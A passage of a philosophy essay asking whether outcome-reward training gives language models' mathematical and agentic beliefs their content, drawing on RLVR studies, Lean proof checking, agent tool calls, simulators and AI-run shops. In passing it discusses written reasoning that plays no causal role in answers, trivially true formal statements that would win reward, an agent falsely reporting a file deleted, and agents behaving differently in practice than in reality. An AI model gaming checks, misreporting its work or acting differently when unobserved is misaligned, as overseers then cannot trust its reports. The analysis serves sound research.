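More problems of the same kind wouldn't expose the error, because a model that used this list, continued correctly, would get the sum of the primes below n right for every n from 10 upwards. A question about how many primes there are below 20 would expose it, because there are 8 and the list has only 7 numbers.

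The example suggests that success can still help determine what mathematical beliefs are about. There is no possible situation in which 9 is prime, so we compare questions instead of situations. A state that works like the belief that 9 is prime leads to wrong answers when the task is to count primes or to factor 9. A state that works like the belief that 7 × 8 = 54 leads to wrong answers on other questions, so the two have different patterns of failure even though neither belief could be true. As with the leap-year tests, though, the method separates only contents that give different results on some question, and training on sums would not distinguish the bad list from the good one.

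The method also requires a state to help cause the answer. Yu and colleagues, whose finding about cut-off reasoning came up in connection with leap years, devised two measures of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They call one of them the causal importance of reasoning:

causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives its final answer after the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T is the probability after all T tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. Suppose p_T is 0.9. If the probability was 0.9 from the first token onward, the score is 0. If it stayed at 0.1 until almost the end, the score is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

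The other measure, sufficiency, is whether someone else could follow the reasoning. Yu and colleagues removed the final answer from the text and gave the rest to a second model, GPT-4o mini, with and without the original question. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model reaches the same answer both times.

The small model in the experiments was Qwen2.5-3B, and the 40 tasks were puzzles. Outcome training reduced sufficiency on 17 of them, nearly as often as it reduced causal importance. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the model tended to write out slopes and line equations that led to the answer. On problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

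To test whether the model needed the reasoning, Yu and colleagues also trained it to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the two versions' scores differed by about 5 percentage points on average, with no advantage for reasoning. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

The effect isn't inevitable. On eight tasks with very low scores, training on 64 worked examples from a stronger model before the outcome training raised causal importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Adding either measure to the reward also raised causal importance without reducing accuracy. The study used small models, and current models may depend more on what they write, particularly for problems they can't solve immediately.

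A model with a low score may still have mathematical beliefs, because it may work out the answer internally before it writes anything. But the outcome reward gives no content to a written line that plays no part in producing the answer.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker such as Lean rejects a proof if any step breaks the rules. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A Lean file contains a statement in a formal language and a proof of it, which can draw on mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. The list with 9 in it would earn no reward, because at some point the model would have to prove that 9 is prime.

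Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists three things to check before accepting that a Lean file proves some claim. The proof has to pass Lean's checks, it mustn't add axioms of its own, and the formal statement has to mean what the informal claim means. Lean can't check the third, because the informal claim isn't part of its input.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

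```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

This mistake would do little damage in training, because a false statement has no correct proof, so no attempt would earn the reward. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and a proof of a line or two would earn the reward. The formal statement is a proxy for the theorem, as a test suite is for a specification.

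Reading the statement can be a lot of work. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture from 1960 and the code proves one of its corollaries.

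AI systems can now prove major theorems and formalize them quickly. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI had the proof formalized in Lean the next day. The result also settles every dimension of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's released manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that mathematicians still have to turn into understanding.

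Nobody had written a proof of local smoothing before, so the models can't have copied one. They also expressed the same mathematics in two different notations, ordinary mathematical prose and Lean. If the same internal states guided both versions, Stalnaker's account would be hard to apply to them, since the two texts share few expressions. But the second version might instead be a line-by-line translation of the first, and we could find out which happened only by studying the models' internal states.

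Perhaps these states are about what follows from the axioms. The reward would then fit the content very closely, and some philosophers have held that mathematical truth is just derivability from axioms. Benacerraf called such views "combinatorial". He thought they made mathematical knowledge easy to explain, since one only has to explain how people check proofs, but that they didn't explain truth. A proof guarantees at best that a statement is true, and a theory still has to explain why it does. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem adds a difficulty, because any consistent system that has axioms one can list and is strong enough for basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

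The original problem also comes back, because whether a statement follows from the axioms is itself a mathematical question, with the same answer in every possible situation. Whether a particular computer accepts a particular file can vary, but a state with that truth condition would be about the verifier.

Hartry Field raised a related question about mathematicians. They are usually right about theorems because they prove them from axioms, but that doesn't explain why they are right about the axioms. In proof-checking training, the system's designers supply the axioms, and no reward depends on whether the axioms are true.

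### The continuum hypothesis

Two collections are the same size if someone could pair off their members with none left over. The whole numbers and the even numbers are the same size in this sense, but Georg Cantor proved that there are more points on a line than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no collection is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the points on a line. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it either, assuming in both cases that the axioms are consistent.

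Lean doesn't use ZFC directly. But Hales explains that one can translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translate a version of that type theory back into ZFC with some very large infinite sets added. Adding those sets doesn't settle the continuum hypothesis.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to prove the hypothesis in Lean. If the axioms are consistent and the checker has no bugs, all eight fail, the rewards are all 0, and GRPO makes no update. Eight attempts to disprove it have the same result, so this reward doesn't change whatever the model was inclined to think about the hypothesis before training. If the file could add the hypothesis or its negation as an axiom, the model could prove whichever one was added in one line. An answer key could reward "true" or "false", but only because whoever wrote the key had chosen that answer.

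The implication depends on whether the continuum hypothesis has a truth value. If it does, it holds in every situation or in none, and a proof-checking reward can't determine which. The builder's purchases could at least distinguish 56 from 54, but no comparable purchase depends on the continuum hypothesis. A belief in it would then have a truth condition that no success in training could have fixed. If the hypothesis has no truth value until mathematicians adopt further axioms, there is no fact that the reward fails to capture, and a model's belief would be just as indefinite as the question.

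### Interpretations that nobody intended

The same axioms can also be true of different things. Suppose every numeral stands for twice its usual number, and "×" means "multiply, then halve". Then "7 × 8 = 56" means that 14 × 16 / 2 = 112, which is true. With similar adjustments to the other symbols, every theorem of arithmetic stays true. A proof checker would accept the same proofs, because it never uses what the symbols stand for.

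This example doesn't trouble a structuralist, since the even numbers form the same pattern as the whole numbers. But other interpretations change the pattern. The usual first-order axioms of arithmetic are also true of structures that contain extra members besides the whole numbers. The axioms of set theory imply that some collections are too large to pair off with the whole numbers. Yet if those axioms are consistent, they are also true of a structure that has no more members than there are whole numbers. This is possible because the structure doesn't contain the pairings that would show its collections to be that small. Gaifman (2004), in *Non standard models in a broader perspective*, argues that anyone who takes set theory to be about genuinely larger collections has to count such a structure as unintended and accept that the formal system doesn't fully capture what the theory is about.

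Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, used results of this kind to challenge the idea that a theory has one determinate subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives one version of the argument. If our total theory of the world is consistent, logic guarantees that some structure makes it true, and that another structure with as many members as there are things in the world also makes it true. If we pair those members one-to-one with the things in the world, the theory is true of the world under an interpretation that nobody intended.

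Causes may exclude such interpretations for a name like "New York", which refers to New York because of how the city has affected the people who talk about it, but they can't do this for "17", because numbers have no effects. Putnam rejected the causal answer even for names, arguing that a theory about causes is just more theory, which the same trick can reinterpret. Much of the later literature is about whether this reply is fair. There is a good case that it isn't, because the causal connection itself would fix the reference, not any sentence describing it. Lewis suggested that some interpretations are better than others because of how the world is, regardless of causes. If so, the ordinary sequence of numbers may be a better candidate than one with extra members for what a model's states refer to, as it may be for a person's.

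Putnam's argument was originally about human theories. A mathematician has also checked only finitely many proofs, and those proofs fit the same unintended structures. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that a model trained with a proof checker is worse off than a human mathematician.

People have a lifetime of counting things, which the checker doesn't provide. If "56" stood for 112, the builder would come home with twice as many tiles as the floor needed. The same kind of failure would count against the doubled numbers for a model that used its arithmetic to stock a warehouse or lay out memory. But nobody counts out an infinite set, so on the continuum hypothesis a mathematician and a trained model both have to rely on axioms, proofs and the words of earlier mathematicians.

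## Tool calls and actions with effects outside the computer

An agent that deletes files, sends emails or moves a robot arm does more than write answers, and its actions can fail the way a trip to the cupboard can. Williams applies the Warsaw argument only to text-only models, and calls an agent that works in a web browser an intermediate case.

### From output to reward

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a file called note.txt, and the agent writes the command `rm -f notes.txt`, with an extra "s". So far the model has only produced text. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, recognises this text as a tool call and runs it. No file has that name, so nothing on the disk changes. Because of the -f option, the command prints no error, and its output is the same as after a real deletion. The agent gets an empty reply and reports that it has finished. If this is a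 training run, a verifier then computes the reward.

We could define success at any link in this chain:

| Link | What success would be | Does the misspelled command succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Output text | The harness recognises a tool call | Yes |
| Tool call | The command runs without an error | Yes |
| Changed state | note.txt is no longer on the disk | No |
| Observation | The reply is the one a real deletion would produce | Yes |
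| Reward | The verifier returns 1 | Only if the verifier doesn't check the disk |

If success means that the file is gone, the internal state that led the agent to write "notes.txt" is a false belief about the file's name. But if it means getting an empty reply, the agent has made no mistake.

Other actions can help settle what the state is about, even without a reward. If the same state led the agent to open or rename the file, either command would produce an error message unless the file was called notes.txt. Even an agent that only wanted to avoid error messages would therefore need the right name for most of what it did, so the name is the best candidate.

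An outcome reward comes at the end of the chain, and it can reinforce a lucky action that came from a false belief. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, tried to prevent this by rewarding beliefs as well. They trained a small language model in a simulated household and a simulated online shop. Before each action, the agent stated its beliefs using a fixed list of possible facts. Its extra reward was

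(checkable beliefs that the next observation supported) / (all checkable beliefs)

so an agent with three supported beliefs out of four got 0.75. The full method, which also compared attempts that shared the same stated beliefs, raised success by up to 20.4 percentage points over GRPO. This suggests that final results alone teach an agent less about its surroundings than they could. It doesn't show that rewards gave the beliefs their content, because the researchers had already decided what each item on the list meant.

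### A file, an email and a dish of water

How closely a reward can follow the result depends on the kind of action.

| | Deleting a file in a sandbox | Sending a real email | Pouring water in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | The command's reply | A notice that the message has gone | A reading on a balance |
| What the user wants | The file gone | A person who reads it and responds | The right amount in the dish |
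| What can come between them | Very little | A wrong address, a spam filter, a busy reader | Drips, spills, a faulty balance |
| How easily training can repeat it | Thousands of times, from a saved copy | Only with stand-ins or by bothering real people | Slowly, using up materials |

In a sandbox, the verifier can inspect the disk that the command changed. The effects of an email happen later and somewhere else, so a verifier that runs immediately can check only that the email was sent.

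*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model had an email tool for ordering from wholesalers, but the tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model. If the model believed that its emails reached outside companies, the belief was false, yet orders based on it could still bring in stock by luck. An email meant for anyone outside the experiment would have failed, so success semantics can still treat the belief as being about outside companies.

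According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), laboratories provide some of the clearest cases of language models affecting the physical world because they already have instruments and protocols. In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 control a robot arm at a laboratory bench. A final measurement can show that an experiment failed without showing which step went wrong, so after each step the agent recorded a claim about what had just happened and checked it against a balance, a camera or another instrument.

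While preparing a gel, the agent thought it was holding a lid that was lying on the bench. It found the lid in its camera images, picked it up again, tested its grip and carried on. We would expect this from an agent with a false belief, because it could cover the dish only if the lid was in its gripper. But instrument readings can be wrong. If a balance read 1 g too high, the agent and the verifier could both accept a dish with too little water.

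### When practice looks just like the real thing

Real emails and experiments are slow to learn from, so developers often build practice environments. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a language model simulates the environment. Its instructions, which begin "You are the environment", are to return what the real one would, including errors. When it has to show existing content it has no access to, such as the text of an old file, it makes up something plausible. An agent could learn to delete files there that never existed on any disk.

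*World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robots in a similar way. The robot's policy acts inside video generated by one model, and another model evaluates whether the task succeeded. On a real robot, policies trained this way performed up to 18 times as well as policies trained only to imitate examples. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from such a simulated world raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.

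Suppose a simulator returns exactly the observations and rewards that a real computer or lab bench would. An agent would end up with the same weights whether it trained in the simulator or in the real setting. What would make its states about real files and dishes rather than simulated ones?

Perhaps an agent's beliefs are about whatever it acts on and gets its observations from. On a real computer this is a file, and in the simulator it is an entry in the simulator's records. The two play the same role, which explains why skills learned in the simulator carry over. But suppose someone asks the agent to delete a real file of passwords while it is still connected to the simulator. The agent deletes the simulator's entry and reports that the file is gone. On this view its belief is true because it is about the entry, even though the passwords are still on the disk.

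On a backward-looking theory, the training environment seems to determine what an agent's states are about. If only simulated files led to rewards, the agent's states are about simulated files. Once deployed, it would then delete real files while representing simulated ones, which is hard to accept. A defender could reply that simulators usually come from recordings of the real thing. *World-Gymnast*'s simulator learned from video of real robots, so real objects partly explain the rewards, much as the fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital partly explains why people write that it is. Landau and Keren also point out that what a state represents can depend on the parts of the system that use it, as well as on its origin.

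Success semantics favours the view that an agent's states are about the environment in which it now acts, because a command on a real computer succeeds only if it changes a real file. This view is attractive because it can explain an agent's mistakes by its false states. Xu and colleagues' agent found that about 0.8 g of water was still on its way to the dish when it stopped pouring, so it began to stop about 0.8 g short of the target. Suppose another agent had learned the same figure in a simulator, but on the real bench 1.2 g arrives after it stops. It would pour 0.4 g too much. If its state is about the real bench, the state is false, and that explains the mistake. If the state is about the simulator, it is true, and we have to say that the agent misapplied it to the bench.

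A drawback of this answer is that what the agent's states are about changes whenever someone connects it to a different environment, even though nothing inside it has changed. I think that is acceptable. "It is raining here" is about London when said in London and about Paris when said in Paris, and a state might similarly mean "the file at this address is out of date". But then training rewards only give the agent its dispositions, and its current connections determine which file or dish a state is about.

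An agent can also have a belief about which environment it is in, provided it would act differently in each. For example, it might send a risky email freely in a practice environment but ask permission before sending a real one. The internal state that causes this difference could have the truth condition that the email is real. In a perfect simulator, the agent couldn't tell whether the email was real, so its belief would sometimes be false, but it would still have a truth condition.

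### Results that change the weights and results that don't

A physical result can become part of an agent's input, or it can be used to change the agent's weights. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) did the latter, training a shared policy to imitate successful attempts by up to 96 robots at tasks such as packing phones. It used failed attempts only to identify which parts of the successful ones the policy should practise more. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% on robots that had collected none of the training data. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) used reinforcement learning with 16 robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and reached an average success rate of 95%.

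In the study with 96 robots, human operators labelled each attempt a success or a failure. Training therefore favoured attempts that left the phone in its box, as far as the operators could tell. An attempt that also damaged the phone in a way nobody could see would still have been labelled a success. *World-Gymnast* is further removed from the object, since its rewards come from a model's judgement of a video that another model made.

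a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs* describes a plan to train AI scientists on real experiments, so that "nature becomes the reinforcement learning environment". This is an investor's account of what a company hopes to do, not a result. It also claims that after predicting a material's properties and making the material, one knows definitively whether the prediction was right. That seems too optimistic, because a bad result could also come from a mistake in making the material or measuring it.

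In *LabApprentice*, the agent recorded what it learned from physical results in a store of programs and notes, which it read at the start of the next run. The model's weights never changed. One task was to split water between two dishes, to within half a gram of a target. None of the first three runs got both dishes right. In the third, the agent measured 0.8 g of water arriving late and stored a rule to stop early, and the next two runs succeeded with a single pour into each dish. The time that the agent and robot needed fell by 22–59% between the first and last runs of each repeated task. When runs were repeated with an empty store, those that were completed took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as the originals. These ratios are rough, because each condition ran only once. The human operator used the instruments' records to decide whether each run had succeeded. *LabEvolver* (2026) also keeps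 an agent's physical experience outside the model's weights.

On success semantics, it doesn't matter whether the agent keeps the figure of 0.8 g in its weights or in its store. The agent is disposed to stop pouring early, and stopping at that point succeeds only if about 0.8 g of water is still to come. Shea's theory may not require a change to the weights either, since the agent kept its rule because of what the balance showed. But the learner was the model together with its store, not the model alone.

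By contrast, a single error message gives an agent evidence about the current situation. The agent may correct its command in response, just as someone who sees an empty cupboard looks elsewhere, but the message needn't establish any lasting behaviour.

In *VLRLA* (2026), a robot's policy receives a record of earlier actions and their rewards as input, and the robot gets better at its tasks without any change to the policy's weights. Unlike most policies, this one could therefore have states about its rewards. That makes it harder to rule out that a state guiding the robot's grip is about what scores well rather than about the cup.

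### Inherited correction and live correction

Feedback during use also lets an agent discover its mistakes. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes live correction from constraint inherited from past correction. People have corrected many errors in textbooks, and a model trained on those textbooks benefits from those corrections. Outcome training adds more. But if Poland moves its capital after training ends, the model can't learn of the change from either kind of past correction, though it could through live correction if it can look up the current law.

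Reynolds assesses whole arrangements, meaning a model together with whatever tools, records and people can affect its output. An arrangement has what he calls corrective control over some matter only if it meets five conditions:

- Information about the matter reaches it.
- It can detect a discrepancy.
- The check doesn't simply repeat the original error.
- The discrepancy is specific enough to act on.
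- It can make the correction in time.

The robot with the missing lid met all five conditions. The camera showed where the lid was without relying on the agent's assumption about the gripper, and the agent could pick the lid up.

Training with a verifier can also meet the five conditions, but only for outputs the verifier covers and only while the verifier is running. As Reynolds points out, a model that learned arithmetic with a checker still can't confirm whether today's figure is right. A user's correction in a chat is live, but it lasts only for that conversation unless the system saves it.

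Reynolds argues that a state can have content even without corrective control. He takes an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, who imagine a person called Izzy, isolated since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber with only a screen of text. They think Izzy's words can refer to things outside the chamber, though Izzy cannot look at those things or measure them.

Both kinds of theory support Reynolds here. Success semantics doesn't require the agent to ever find out whether its actions succeeded. On Shea's theory, the feedback that fixes content can all have happened in the past. Outcome training could therefore give a state a truth condition and still leave the finished model unable to detect when the state is false.

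Reynolds also predicts which tools should reduce which errors. For example, access to records should help a medical system with questions about guidelines, while a measuring instrument should help it with questions about a particular patient. He proposes this as an experiment and accepts that a simpler account, based on the information each tool supplies, could predict the same result.

### Agents that run businesses

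Running a business gives an agent plenty of live feedback, but the agent may not make lasting use of it. In Project Vend, a model ran a shop that lost money. Someone questioned the shop's 25% discount for Anthropic employees, given that they made up 99% of its customers. The model agreed and announced it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

A later instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer Claude models had better tools and instructions, and weeks with a loss became much rarer. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Anthropic hadn't trained any of these models to be a shopkeeper, so sales and losses gave them information during use but weren't used to train them. In the first phase, Anthropic had mentioned reinforcement learning on business decisions as something to try in the longer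 term.

Andon Labs has since let agents run larger businesses, again to test them in use and not to train them. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm that opened with a budget of $21,000. In about a month, the agent spent over $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. An Andon Labs employee suggested that the agent forgot its past orders once they dropped out of its context window, the limited text it can take in at once. If so, the agent may have failed through ignorance, like the person who never thought about the lock on the cupboard. It may have had no belief about the earlier orders at all, rather than a false belief that the café was short of gloves.

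KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes another agent, which was given $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that this agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of staff rules it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that by September the store was losing money quickly and had no customers when a reporter visited.

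In a more recent trial, three current models each ran five real businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, and sold nothing. Profit is a real result that needs no judge. But if one model had made 15 attempts like these in training, with profit over the 77 hours as the reward, GRPO would have reinforced the attempts that lost least, including those in which the model hardly tried and sold nothing.

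## Whether outcome training creates representations or reuses them

GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails, so it can reinforce only what a model already does at least sometimes. When an attempt succeeds early in GRPO training, the internal states behind it must come from previous training, which for a base model means text prediction, and their content may come from there too. Outcome rewards might then make the model use those states more often without changing what they are about.

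Training might instead build new states, whose content would be harder to attribute to text prediction. Most researchers who have studied the question were interested in whether outcome training gives models new abilities, not in content, and they began by counting correct answers.

### A hundred attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. It will probably fail on a single try, but the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

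1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training raises a model's per-attempt success rate from 2% to 50%, pass@1 rises by 48 percentage points, while pass@100 rises only from 87% to almost 100%. Training may only have made an existing kind of answer more probable, even though the gain in pass@1 looks like a new ability.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually sample n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The standard estimator is

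pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. In the earlier group of eight attempts at the primes problem, two were correct, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. Averaging over all the problems in a benchmark gives the benchmark's score.

A model that scores low on a problem may still be able to solve it. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution by chance. A model with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt would still fail 1,024 times in a row about 5% of the time. In these studies, a new ability can therefore only mean a success rate high enough to observe.

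### Whether base models catch up

With enough attempts, base models caught up with trained ones and then overtook them, as Yue, Chen and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). One of their runs trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with these results on the same problems:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
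|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training more than quadrupled the success rate on a single attempt but slightly reduced the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math contest, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' ways of reasoning were already present in the base models.

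But a base model may get the right answer without reasoning correctly. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was valid.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked the reasoning on a larger scale. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on about 17,000 problems. When only the answer counted, the base model caught up as before. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was less clear on two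 other sets of problems, and it showed no improvement on a set that included a lot of physics.

Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, which makes the result less certain, though they inspected doubtful cases themselves. They also found gains on programming problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass the tests. A trained model with 7 billion weights outperformed the model it was trained from on most versions of one benchmark, even when both had many attempts.

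Wen and colleagues also explain mathematically how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts, and correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. In a large group of attempts, GRPO gives those with correct reasoning an average advantage of about +1.46 and those with flawed reasoning about −0.36.

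This works only if correct reasoning is more likely to produce the right answer. Particular mistakes can be exceptions, such as the list of primes that includes 9 and still gives 77. Wen and colleagues assume that it holds on average because text prediction has already given the model a sense of which steps follow logically from others. So even in their defence of outcome training, the rewards select among ways of reasoning that the model already had.

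### What longer training adds

The early experiments may have stopped too soon. ProRL, a method introduced in 2025, runs reinforcement learning for longer, partly by preventing the model's answers from becoming too uniform. The ProRL paper argues that base models catch up with trained ones mainly in areas they already know well, and that training can greatly extend their reasoning elsewhere.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models on 3,404 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. The later of two ProRL models solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On one graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier ProRL model got 96% right on the first attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, that ProRL model stayed ahead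 up to the largest number of attempts. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so it wasn't a pure base model.

Changes in the total can therefore hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some became solvable even though the base model had failed all 256 attempts at them, while a larger number stopped being solvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to training settling on a wrong approach before sampling the right one, which can happen on problems the base model rarely solves.

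A model can start solving a new problem without forming a new kind of internal state. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can learn to solve long problems by getting better at steps they could already do. For example, a model that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time will complete all 20 in 0.08% of attempts, and would probably not succeed even once in 256 tries. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time.

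### Rewards that ignore the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

Shao and colleagues think this happened because GRPO limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities in a way that favours responses that were already likely. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math solved many problems by writing code without running it. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. Similar rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

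Gupta and Joshi describe two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. Gains outside the Qwen family support the other explanation, that stronger models benefit more. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

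The starting model seems to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same responses with the same random rewards, and the results differed.

The argument that outcome rewards fix content requires training to reinforce answers *because* they are correct. These experiments show why an increase in accuracy isn't enough to establish that. Suppose two copies of a model both learn to reason in code more often, one from random rewards and the other from rewards for correct answers. Even if they ended up with the same accuracy, on Shea's theory correct answers would be the standard of success only for the second copy, because correctness played no part in what the first one learned.

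### What changes inside the network

We can also look for new states by comparing a model's weights before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged in the released models examined, while training on written examples changed most of the weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were effectively unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.

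Changing 14% of the weights can still be a large adjustment, because the base model has 671 billion weights and 14% is about 94 billion. The changes also appeared in nearly every part of the networks, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that they weren't confined to a few directions in the space of possible changes. We can't tell whether a network has new states by counting the weights that changed, because a small change to the connections might create one and a large change might not.

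Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild trained models from their base models. They sorted the trained models' reasoning into kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found a direction in which they could push the base model's internal activity to induce that step. The base model then wrote the solutions, while the trained model was used to determine when to apply each push.

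Venhoff and colleagues steered base models along directions fitted to the trained models' output. For models that had learned only from outcome rewards, this recovered about 76% of the improvement from training, although it steered just 5–12% of the tokens. For models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, it recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that outcome training mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. Fitting the directions to the trained models' output gave the base models some help, but the same fitting was much less successful for the models trained by imitation.

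Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, swapped individual tokens instead. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time.

| How the model wrote its solutions | Correct in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
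| Same opening, and the base model's own preferred token wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The base model could therefore write most of a successful solution once something else had made a few of the choices. But those choices mattered, since the solutions were nearly twice as long with them, and the base model's own preferences at the same points gave a much smaller gain. Outcome training at least partly produced whatever leads the trained model to choose differently at those points.

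Other researchers have looked for new features, which are patterns of internal activity that their tools identify as units. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly kept the base model's features and changed how much the model used them, while training on examples added many new ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features that were inactive early in training and later became linked to reasoning, and describes them as apparently built from scratch. These features are the most direct evidence of new states, though they might have been inactive at first because nothing in the model's early responses triggered them.

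Even a feature that appears only after training may not represent anything new about the world. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) examines a small model that had learned to call tools. Strengthening one feature specific to the trained model raised the rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on a test of 40 prompts. But the most distinctive features seemed to detect the template for a tool call, not the idea of using a tool. The method also reserves some features for one model, and the clear separation between the features of the original and trained models disappeared without that rule.

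### Agents and larger models

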